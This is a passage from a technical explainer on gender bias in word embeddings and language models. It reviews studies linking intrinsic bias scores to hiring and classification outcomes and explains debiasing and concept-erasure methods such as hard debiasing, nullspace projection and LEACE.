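The researchers represented the text in three ways. The first, a bag of words, records which words occur in a biography and uses no embedding. The second averages the words' vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns vectors for parts of words. The third is a recurrent neural network that starts from the same fastText vectors but processes the words in order and learns how much weight to give each.

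For each occupation, they compared the true positive rates for women and men, as equal opportunity requires. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. In other occupations too, it tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was in the minority.

The researchers also removed the first names from the test biographies, swapped "he" with "she" and "Mr" with "Ms", and counted how many predictions changed. Finally, they "scrubbed" the biographies by deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles, and repeated the comparison.

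| Text representation | Predictions that changed after the swap | Correlation between the gap and the share of women, full text | The same correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still followed the existing imbalances.

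The remaining text contained proxies for gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations and trained classifiers to guess gender from the scrubbed biographies. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most informative. The researchers compare scrubbing to the curtain used in blind orchestra auditions. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

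The bag-of-words version has no vectors learned from outside text, yet its gaps followed the imbalances about as closely as those of the other two versions. The labelled biographies were enough to produce the gaps, so this study is doubtful evidence that bias in embeddings reaches decisions, though people often cite it for that.

Two other results do suggest that the vectors contribute. Predictions from averaged embeddings were more than twice as likely to change after the swap as predictions from the bag of words. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained a neural network only on scrubbed biographies, none of which contained the word "she", and then tested it on biographies that did. It gave "she" much more attention than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to the embedding, which lets a network respond to words that were missing from its training examples. For instance,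 a network that had learned to use "women" as a clue could treat "she" in a similar way because the two words have similar vectors. However, attention alone doesn't prove that the word changed any predictions.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Suppose a recruiter uses the bag-of-words classifier to search a pool that includes 10,000 surgeons. If 14.6% of them are women, as in the test data, there are 1,460 women and 8,540 men. The classifier finds 54.5% of the women, or about 796, and 71% of the men, or about 6,063. Women therefore make up 11.6% of the surgeons the recruiter sees.

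In general, if women are a share π of the people in an occupation, and the classifier recognises a share T_w of the women and T_m of the men, then women's share of the people it finds is

π T_w / (π T_w + (1 − π) T_m)

This is smaller than π whenever T_w is smaller than T_m. The ratio of women to men is multiplied by T_w / T_m, which for surgeons is 0.545 / 0.71, or about 0.77.

If the people found in one round become the pool for the next, the share of women shrinks again. With the same two rates, it falls from 14.6% to 11.6%, then to 9.2% and 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran similar simulations in which the gap also changed with the share of women, following the pattern in their data. In that case, a minority's share shrinks faster as it gets smaller.

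Real professions also gain members in ways no classifier controls, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the calculation shows why a gap in true positive rates is worse when it works against the sex already in the minority. Equally large gaps unrelated to existing imbalances would make some occupations more balanced and others less.

### Changing the vectors and watching the result

A better way to test whether an embedding's bias reaches a task is to change the embedding and see whether the task's results change too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did this with word2vec and fastText in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They raised or lowered an embedding's bias by removing selected sentences from its training text or, after training, by moving the vectors of selected words closer together or further apart. After each change they measured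 the embedding's bias with WEAT, trained a program on the new vectors and measured the program's bias.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested this with WinoBias, which has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and matching ones with "she". A program is biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. To measure gender bias, the researchers compared the program's performance on tweets aimed at women and on other tweets.

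They found no consistent relationship. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the program's bias for word2vec vectors but none for fastText vectors. For hate speech in English, the direction of the relationship depended on how they changed the embedding. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation for gender.

Even with unmodified embeddings, the gender gap in English depended on which embedding the program used. With fastText, the program's precision (the share of its hate-speech labels that were correct) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers at the main conferences since January 2020 that had used WEAT or its version for sentences, and they advised researchers to stop treating WEAT as a measure of progress in debiasing.

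Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the WEAT lists in this comparison concerned subjects such as maths and art, or career and family, while WinoBias concerns occupations. This is a problem because an embedding could link men with maths without linking them with medicine. They therefore took the words for WEAT from WinoBias, used the same kind of words to modify the embeddings, and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings.

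| Task | WEAT with words taken from the task | WEAT with the standard gender lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The figures are rank correlations between WEAT scores and the program's bias, for both kinds of embedding and several ways of scoring the program. The top left cell is the best evidence that bias in static vectors can affect a downstream task, because the researchers altered the vectors and the program's behaviour changed accordingly. But the test was close to a best case for finding an effect, since they changed the links between certain job titles and gender, then tested the program on those same titles.

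Hate speech is harder to predict from the vectors. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, but they haven't tested that explanation. They also warn that a WEAT score of zero doesn't prove a program is fair. At that score, the coreference program still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar problem in language models. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when researchers computed them all from the same dataset. It explained only 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic results when they computed it from WinoBias instead.

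### Bias learned from the task's own data

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The model can also learn a bias during this step. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of the original model's bias remains after fine-tuning, using the same collection of biographies with the pronouns removed.

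They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model related to BERT. To measure its bias before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities it assigned to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", after correcting for how common each pronoun was. They then fine-tuned it to predict occupations from biographies and compared the true positive rates for biographies that had originally used "he" and "she".

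Debiasing the model beforehand reduced its pronoun bias as intended but made little difference to the classifications. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their biographies classified correctly. The ratio was the same for the bag-of-words classifier in the 2019 study, which correctly classified 71% of male surgeons' biographies and 54.5% of female surgeons'.

Steed and colleagues also replaced the pretrained model with one whose weights were random before fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model, but the two models' biases across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93. This is strong evidence that, for this task, a model can learn the bias from the biographies alone.

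A statistical analysis supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. A reduction in the original pronoun bias equal to the one debiasing achieved for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the training data hardly changed the pattern of bias when Steed and colleagues tried it. They removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", and the new pattern still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. The share of women in an occupation evidently stands in for something else in the text, perhaps the way people write about women and men in the same job.

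Pretraining mattered more in their second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention certain groups, for example by using the word "gay". When the researchers deleted every mention of such groups from the fine-tuning data, a model with random weights lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept it. Steed and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. This resembles the network that responded to "she" without ever having seen it in a biography. In both cases, the task's training data lacked a word, and the model could use what it had learned elsewhere.

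Debiasing a model before fine-tuning can sometimes help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested a different approach on four tasks, including predicting occupations from short biographies. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task while penalising bias, then fine-tuned it again on another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in the later task.

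### Prompts and chat models

Many users of newer models write a prompt instead of fine-tuning. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its existing biases are more likely to survive. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this both by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each answer and by prompting it with a question.

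The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that bias transfers, and point out that earlier studies had used different measures before and after adaptation. But using the same measure on the same sentences makes a high correlation much easier to get. The "intrinsic" score is also a test of how the model answers, so the result gives little support to scores computed from word vectors.

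The size of the bias can also change while the correlation stays high. In the largest Llama model, a simple prompt reduced the average gap between "he" and "she" from 22% to 10%, but the occupations stayed in much the same order. The gap depended even more on the sentence: in the smaller Llama model, it was 49% when the pronoun could refer to either person and 7% when the sentence made clear which one it meant. As with the nearly identical student pages, the stereotype had the most influence when the model had little other information.

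In a recent experiment on social class, reported in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, using records that gave them plenty of information besides the names. Only the names changed; the records stayed identical.

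For five of the eight models, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname on the scores was too small to matter by a threshold set in advance (0.1 standard deviations). The other three results were imprecise or borderline. Across the models, the strength of the association correlated only 0.20 with its effect on decisions. Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation well, and gender might work differently from surnames. But the Gemini result, which doesn't depend on the correlation, shows that a strong association in a model can have almost no effect on its decisions when it has a detailed record to judge.

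### Searching through résumés

Text-embedding models are the closest modern equivalent of the hypothetical search engine. A recruitment site turns each profile and job description into a vector, then lists the profiles whose vectors are most similar to the job's. No one needs to train a classifier on past hiring decisions, so any gender bias in the ranking comes from the embedding model or the texts.

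*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traces such a bias inside search models of this type. Earlier research had found that these models often score documents about men higher than versions about women or gender-neutral ones. Chen and colleagues found that the signal starts in the input embeddings, the table of word vectors at the bottom of the model. It then passes through a few components near the top that also help match the words of a query with those of a document. When the researchers adjusted the input embeddings, the differences in scores disappeared, though the effect was not specific to gender. This is much more direct evidence than a correlation of a path from word vectors to rankings, and it comes from models far newer than word2vec.

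In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan audited résumé search by adding names associated with different races and genders to English résumés, and found significant disparities. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann et al., 2026) points out that the audit did not check the quality of the search results. A model that ranked people at random would show no gender bias but would be useless to a recruiter.

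Jouanneau and colleagues at Malt, a French platform for freelancers, generated 4,019 artificial profiles in five languages, modelled on patterns in 660,000 real ones. They had a language model rate how well each profile fitted each of 400 searches and project descriptions. For 669 profiles they also made a twin that differed only in pronouns, gendered job titles and grammatical endings, so a fair search should rank the two equally.

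They found disparities in languages with grammatical gender. Models of similar size differed markedly, and larger models weren't consistently fairer. Some models did well on both fairness and search quality. Because the twins have no gendered names or differences in career history, the test could miss bias that depends on either.

Removing explicit signs of gender doesn't remove gender from newer vectors either. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 artificial applicants. A classifier given an applicant's qualifications and a vector for their biography identified gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. With the explicit signs removed, accuracy was still 75% to 80%. OpenAI's larger text-embedding model gave the highest figure, and the old GloVe vectors were in the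 middle of the range.

This shows that the information is available, but not that a hiring program would use it. Training favors using it if gender helps predict the scores the program learns from, as it does when those scores come from biased employers.

### When the bias favours women

Most recent studies have found that chat models prefer women when screening résumés, despite the associations between men and careers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and compared how often they accepted male and female candidates. Ten favoured women, by between 0.18 percentage points (Gemma-4-31B) and 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Two showed no clear difference, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, significantly favoured men.

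Other audits found bias in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models consistently preferred women. As an exception, it cites Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. The wording of the task can therefore change the result.

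A model can favour a group in hiring and still disadvantage it in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them. Yet they recommended lower pay for the women, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. An auditor who checked only hiring would have found bias only in women's favour.

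These results weaken the case for predicting decisions from word associations. All eight models in the 2024 study by Bai and colleagues, including members of the Claude 3 family, linked boys with science. Yet Claude 3 Haiku, from the same family, had the largest preference for women in the hiring audit. A prediction based on word associations would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

Safety training may explain why models favour women. In the audit of thirteen models, those that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, and the study describes this pattern as consistent with a common cause in how developers train models to behave. That remains a guess, because the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. If it is right, developers have changed how the models respond to a name without removing the underlying associations.

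### What to do with an intrinsic score

If one embedding model has half the WEAT score of another, that alone isn't a good reason for a recruitment company to choose it. Unless someone has shown that the score predicts results for the kind of search the company runs and the kinds of words it uses, the model with the lower score could easily produce the more biased ranking. The company also can't use the score to estimate how many women it would overlook.

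The score is more useful for deciding what to test. If the vectors for "surgeon" and "programmer" are much closer to male words than to female ones, the company has a reason to test searches for those jobs first. It should test other searches too, since the program may have learned other biases from its own training data. Intrinsic scores are still suitable for studying texts themselves, like the historian's old job advertisements.

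Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that testing the finished system may be no more work than searching for an intrinsic measure that predicts its behaviour. The easiest such test is to swap names and pronouns, but it can't detect bias that works through proxies, such as a women's sports team or a style of writing.

To find that kind of bias, a company has to compare true positive rates for real women and men, which takes more data than many companies have. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a gap as large as the one for surgeons in *Bias in Bios* requires about 130 female and 130 male surgeons. If 14.6% of surgeons are women, the company would need about 900 surgeons' biographies to find enough women. Detecting a gap of five points would require roughly 1,400 people of each sex. An intrinsic score takes seconds to compute and needs no data about people, which probably explains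 much of its popularity.

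## Can gender be removed from an embedding?

Deleting the gender direction from an embedding takes a few lines of code and improves most intrinsic bias scores. Removing all gender information is much harder because other parts of the vectors also reveal gender. Later methods can prevent simple classifiers from predicting gender, and the newest have had some success with more powerful classifiers.

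### Hard debiasing

The best-known method, hard debiasing, comes from the 2016 paper in which Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender bias in embeddings. It edits a trained embedding in three steps and doesn't need the training text.

The first step finds the gender direction g from pairs such as "she" and "he". The program computes the midpoint μ of each pair, subtracts it from both words, and adds up the results in a table:

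C = Σ (w − μ)ᵀ (w − μ) / 2

The sum runs over both words in all ten pairs, and g is the direction in which the remainders vary most.

The second step, "neutralize", removes the gender component from every word that should be neutral, then rescales the result to length 1:

w_new = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|, where w_g = (w · g) g

The third step, "equalize", deals with pairs that should differ only in gender. In the original embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Neutralizing "babysit" doesn't fully correct this, because the vectors for the two grandparents also differ in other ways. The program therefore gives both words the same non-gender part, ν, which is their midpoint without its gender component. It then places them at equal distances on either side of zero along g:

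w_new = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

In this invented example, the first number in each vector is its gender component. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.28, 0, 0.96), and "babysit", already neutralized, is (0, 1, 0). The dot product of "babysit" is 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". The midpoint of the pair is (0.16, 0.4, 0.48), and removing its gender component gives ν = (0, 0.4, 0.48). Equalizing changes "grandmother" to (0.78, 0.4, 0.48) and "grandfather" to (−0.78, 0.4, 0.48), so "babysit" now has a dot product of 0.4 with both.

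Equalizing also deletes some real differences in meaning. Lawyers grandfather a regulation, but nobody grandmothers one.

Removing gender from an embedding also requires deciding which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find similar words among the embedding's 3 million entries. This brought the list to 6,449 words, and they treated everything else as neutral. The classifier's F-score on held-out words was only 0.63, where 1 would mean it found every gender-specific word and flagged no others. If the classifier misses a gender-specific word, the method also removes the gender association that is part of that word's definition.

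Crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before hard debiasing and 6% after it. The program now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". The vectors remained about as useful, with scores on two word-similarity tests going from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and accuracy on a standard set of analogies staying at 57.0%.

Analogies are a weak measure of bias, and this test was almost bound to improve. After the program equalizes "she" and "he", the difference between them points exactly along g. Two neutralized words don't differ along g, so the analogy formula gives the pair a score of 0, however strongly people associate one word with women and the other with men. The fall to 6% confirms that the method removed the gender direction, but it can't show whether gender remains elsewhere in the vectors.

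### Soft debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe

Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a compromise, soft debiasing, which reduces the gender components without necessarily setting them to zero. It applies a single linear transformation T to the whole embedding, and chooses T to minimise

|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ |(TN)ᵀ(Tg)|²

W holds all the word vectors, and N holds the vectors for neutral words. The first term measures how much the dot products between words have changed, and the second measures how much gender is left in the neutral words. A large λ gives nearly the same result as neutralizing. With λ set to 0.2, the method removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing did.

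Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two objections to hard debiasing. Mistakes in the list of neutral words carry over into the vectors, and some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that the method deletes. They trained a new version of GloVe that moves gender into one reserved number at the end of each vector, where a user can keep it or drop it. They did this by adding two terms to GloVe's training objective:

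J = J_GloVe + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition towards opposite extremes of the reserved number. J_E penalises any gender component in the rest of a neutral word's vector.

The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in gender-neutral GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But gender-neutral GloVe was better at telling definitions from stereotypes. A program using it to choose which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she" picked the definitional pair, such as waiter–waitress, 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing. Most of the definitional pairs had also been used in training. On 40 questions built from two pairs not used in training, the program was right 75% of the time with gender-neutral GloVe and 25% after hard debiasing.

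Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a coreference program. On the WinoBias sentences, the program scored 30.2 points higher with ordinary GloVe when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The gap was 20.5 points with gender-neutral GloVe, 16.1 when its reserved number was removed, and 15.7 with hard debiasing. Scores on ordinary text hardly changed. Editing the vectors therefore roughly halved the bias at best, even in a task that relies heavily on the link between job titles and pronouns.

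### What is left after the gender direction is gone

A small invented example shows why some gender information survives. Let the first of three numbers again be the gender component, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.872

Neutralizing sets the first number to 0 and rescales the rest, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Neither word now has any gender component, but their cosine has fallen only to 0.80, so they are still neighbours.

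The word "captain", at (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48), becomes (0, −0.8, 0.6). The second number is positive for "nurse" and "receptionist", which leaned female, and negative for "captain", which leaned male. A classifier trained only on "nurse" and "captain" could learn this rule and correctly classify "receptionist" as a word that used to lean female.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real embeddings can retain gender information after debiasing. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the Google News embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard clustering program, given no gender labels, to sort the hard-debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

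They also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original gender lean of 88.9% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Gender-neutral GloVe was no better overall at removing gender information, with accuracies of 85.6% for clustering and 96.5% for the classifier.

Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by its neighbours, counting how many of the words closest to each occupation had originally leaned male. After hard debiasing, this count still correlated with the occupation's original gender component at 0.61, down from 0.75. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". All three WEAT gender tests also remained statistically significant when run with first names.

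These results show that hard debiasing does not make an embedding gender-neutral. A hiring program that learned to mark down "receptionist" from biased decisions could still mark down similar words, even without using pronouns. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more realistic danger than stereotyped analogies, which they call "party tricks".

The figures probably overstate how much of what remains is stereotype, though. The words tested were the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary, and the top of the female list included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related to women for reasons other than prejudice. "Nurse" and "caregiver" also belong together because both jobs involve care. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately tried to preserve similarities within groups such as fashion words. Breaking up every cluster that happens to match gender would remove much of what makes the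 embedding useful.

### When debiasing made a classifier worse

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019), co-written by one of the inventors of hard debiasing, tests the method on a downstream task: predicting people's occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The researchers trained neural networks on this task and measured the average gap between the true positive rates for women and men. They also trained a second classifier to guess each person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

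| Method | Occupation accuracy | Average gap between women and men | Accuracy of gender guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Pronouns and similar words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap almost a third larger. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the removal of gender components from neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. Those components vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the person's gender, and this variation had masked the much clearer signal from words like "she".

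As a made-up example, suppose the gendered words add 5 to the total for a woman's biography and subtract 5 from a man's, while the neutral words add anything from −20 to 20. A total of 8 could then belong to either. Hard debiasing made gender easier to detect because it sets the neutral words' contribution to 0, so the total is always 5 for a woman and −5 for a man.

Strong debiasing removes the gender component from every word, including "she" and "he", and gives the two words in each equalized pair the same vector. This narrowed the gap about as much as deleting the gendered words from the text, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it didn't remove gender altogether. The gender classifier was still right 66% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common gender.

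The result also complicates the distinction between definitional and stereotypical associations. Keeping gender in "she" and removing it from "nurse" seems right given what the words mean, but "she" is also the most direct evidence of a person's gender in a program that reads biographies.

### Hiding gender from every linear classifier

Researchers could use a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's to define success better. In concept erasure, they remove information until a classifier can no longer detect it, instead of choosing a direction by hand. Most work on concept erasure concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold.

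Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated. If a is the vector of the classifier's weights, each round changes every vector x to

x_new = x − (x · a) a / |a|²

The classifier then gives every word the same score. This method is called iterative nullspace projection. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors whose product with its weights is zero. In the example with "nurse" and "captain", one round would remove the first number and the next would remove the second.

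"Null It Out" repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict whether a word leaned female or male, then removed the direction the classifier used. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using thousands of words with a strong lean, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, or chance. The learned directions worked better than ones chosen by people. Removing ten of them lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten based on pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. The method also broke up the clusters of female-leaning and male-leaning words that Gonen and Goldberg had found. However, the correlation between an occupation's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

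On the *Bias in Bios* data, erasure reduced the gap between women and men by about half when each biography was represented by the sum of its words' fastText vectors, from 0.184 to 0.089, but occupation accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 73.0%. (These gaps are root mean squares across occupations, which give large gaps more weight, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table.)

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other and removed only the resulting direction. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of projection had, and it changed the rest of the embedding less.

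Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. A linear classifier can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors exactly when the average vector is the same for both groups:

E[x | woman] = E[x | man]

If the average embedding is the same for women and men, then any weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, a · x + c, also has the same average for both groups. The losses normally used in training are convex, so spreading a group's scores out around their average can't reduce that group's average loss. A linear classifier therefore can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving everyone the same score, based only on how many women and men there are. If the averages differ, shifting the weights slightly towards the difference reduces the loss below that level.

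The LEACE method makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. Let δ be the women's average minus the men's, μ the average over everyone, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For two groups, the formula comes down to

x_new = x − k δ, where k = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Every vector moves by k times δ, where δ is the vector from the women's average to the men's. On average, k is exactly 1 higher for women than for men, so the women's average moves by δ relative to the men's, and the two averages become equal.

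Belrose and colleagues applied this to BERT's vectors for the same biographies. With the original occupation classifier, the gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, as a company that bought such vectors might, the gap rose back to 0.158. The retrained classifier could no longer detect gender with a linear rule, but it could still learn from other patterns in the biographies to recognise women less often in some jobs.

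### Nonlinear classifiers

Two groups can have the same average vector and still be distinguishable. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both groups, so LEACE would change nothing. But a program could still identify each person's gender by multiplying their two numbers, which gives 1 for each woman and −1 for each man.

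Even a straight line can do better than chance here, since one that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four people correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the loss that a classifier minimises in training, not the accuracy of every possible line.

Real vectors behave similarly. After the 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network still recovered the words' gender lean with 85.0% accuracy. Another kind of nonlinear classifier, which Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. One nonlinear classifier's failure to recover gender is therefore weak evidence that another will fail.

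Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering gender without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain a person's gender in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect.

Two recent methods nevertheless try to remove all statistical dependence on gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari et al., 2026) found that earlier nonlinear methods left women and men distinguishable within each profession in the biographies. The paper's own method made the two groups overlap while keeping the professions apart. It also preserved more useful information on vectors from more capable language models, which separate gender from other content more cleanly.

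Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, improved on that result with a pair of neural networks. An encoder e turns the original vector x into an erased vector, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the erased vector and the person's gender, c. Training minimises

|x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

averaged over the data. HSIC is a measure of dependence that is zero only when two things are statistically independent. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder has no need to keep it, but it does have to keep everything else.

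Simai and colleagues proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased vector is independent of gender, then no classifier of any kind can recover gender, and no other erased vector could preserve more of the original. Training on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which isn't true of biographies, since women and men tend to work in different jobs. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did only a little damage.

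### Erasing gender when the task depends on it

The link between gender and occupation is also a problem for linear erasure, and no algorithm can solve it. Suppose 30% of the women and 10% of the men in a set of applicants are nurses. A useful score for whether someone is a nurse averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender. Women then average 0.3 and men 0.1, so the score correlates with gender.

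Erasure has to make those averages equal. It could subtract 0.1 from every woman's score and add 0.1 to every man's, which brings both averages to 0.2. But female nurses now average 0.9 and male nurses 1.1, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can use the score to guess their gender, which they could not do before erasure.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is general. Let p_w and p_m be the shares of women and men who are nurses, and let s₁ and s₀ be the average scores of nurses and non-nurses. If the score reveals nothing about gender within either occupational group, then the women's overall average minus the men's is

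(p_w − p_m)(s₁ − s₀)

If a linear score has the same average for women and men among nurses, and also among everyone else, its overall averages for women and men can match only if women and men are equally likely to be nurses or if nurses have the same average score as everyone else. So when gender is related to the task, an engineer can hide gender from linear classifiers across the whole population or within each occupation, but doing both destroys the linear information that the task needs.

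The choice resembles the one between demographic parity and equalized odds. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020, and in each round they trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues instead adapted LEACE to equalize the averages within each group. They tested on images, not text. After ordinary LEACE, the supposedly erased attributes were still detectable within task groups in photographs of celebrities, in all four models they tried. In chest X-rays, the adapted version recovered most of the accuracy in diagnosing a collapsed lung that ordinary LEACE had lost.

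Their version requires someone to specify the task in advance. That suits a hospital sharing data for one diagnosis, but not the maker of a general-purpose embedding.

### Erasure inside a language model

A language model computes new vectors at every layer, so erasing gender once at the start isn't enough if later layers can recover it from the context. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to each layer in turn, passing the edited vectors on to the next. They tested this by removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from several models. In the smallest LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Erasing information that a model relies on can therefore make its predictions much worse, even with a method designed to do little damage.

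Gender appears to be much easier to suppress. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in a simulated hiring process. They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, varying only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

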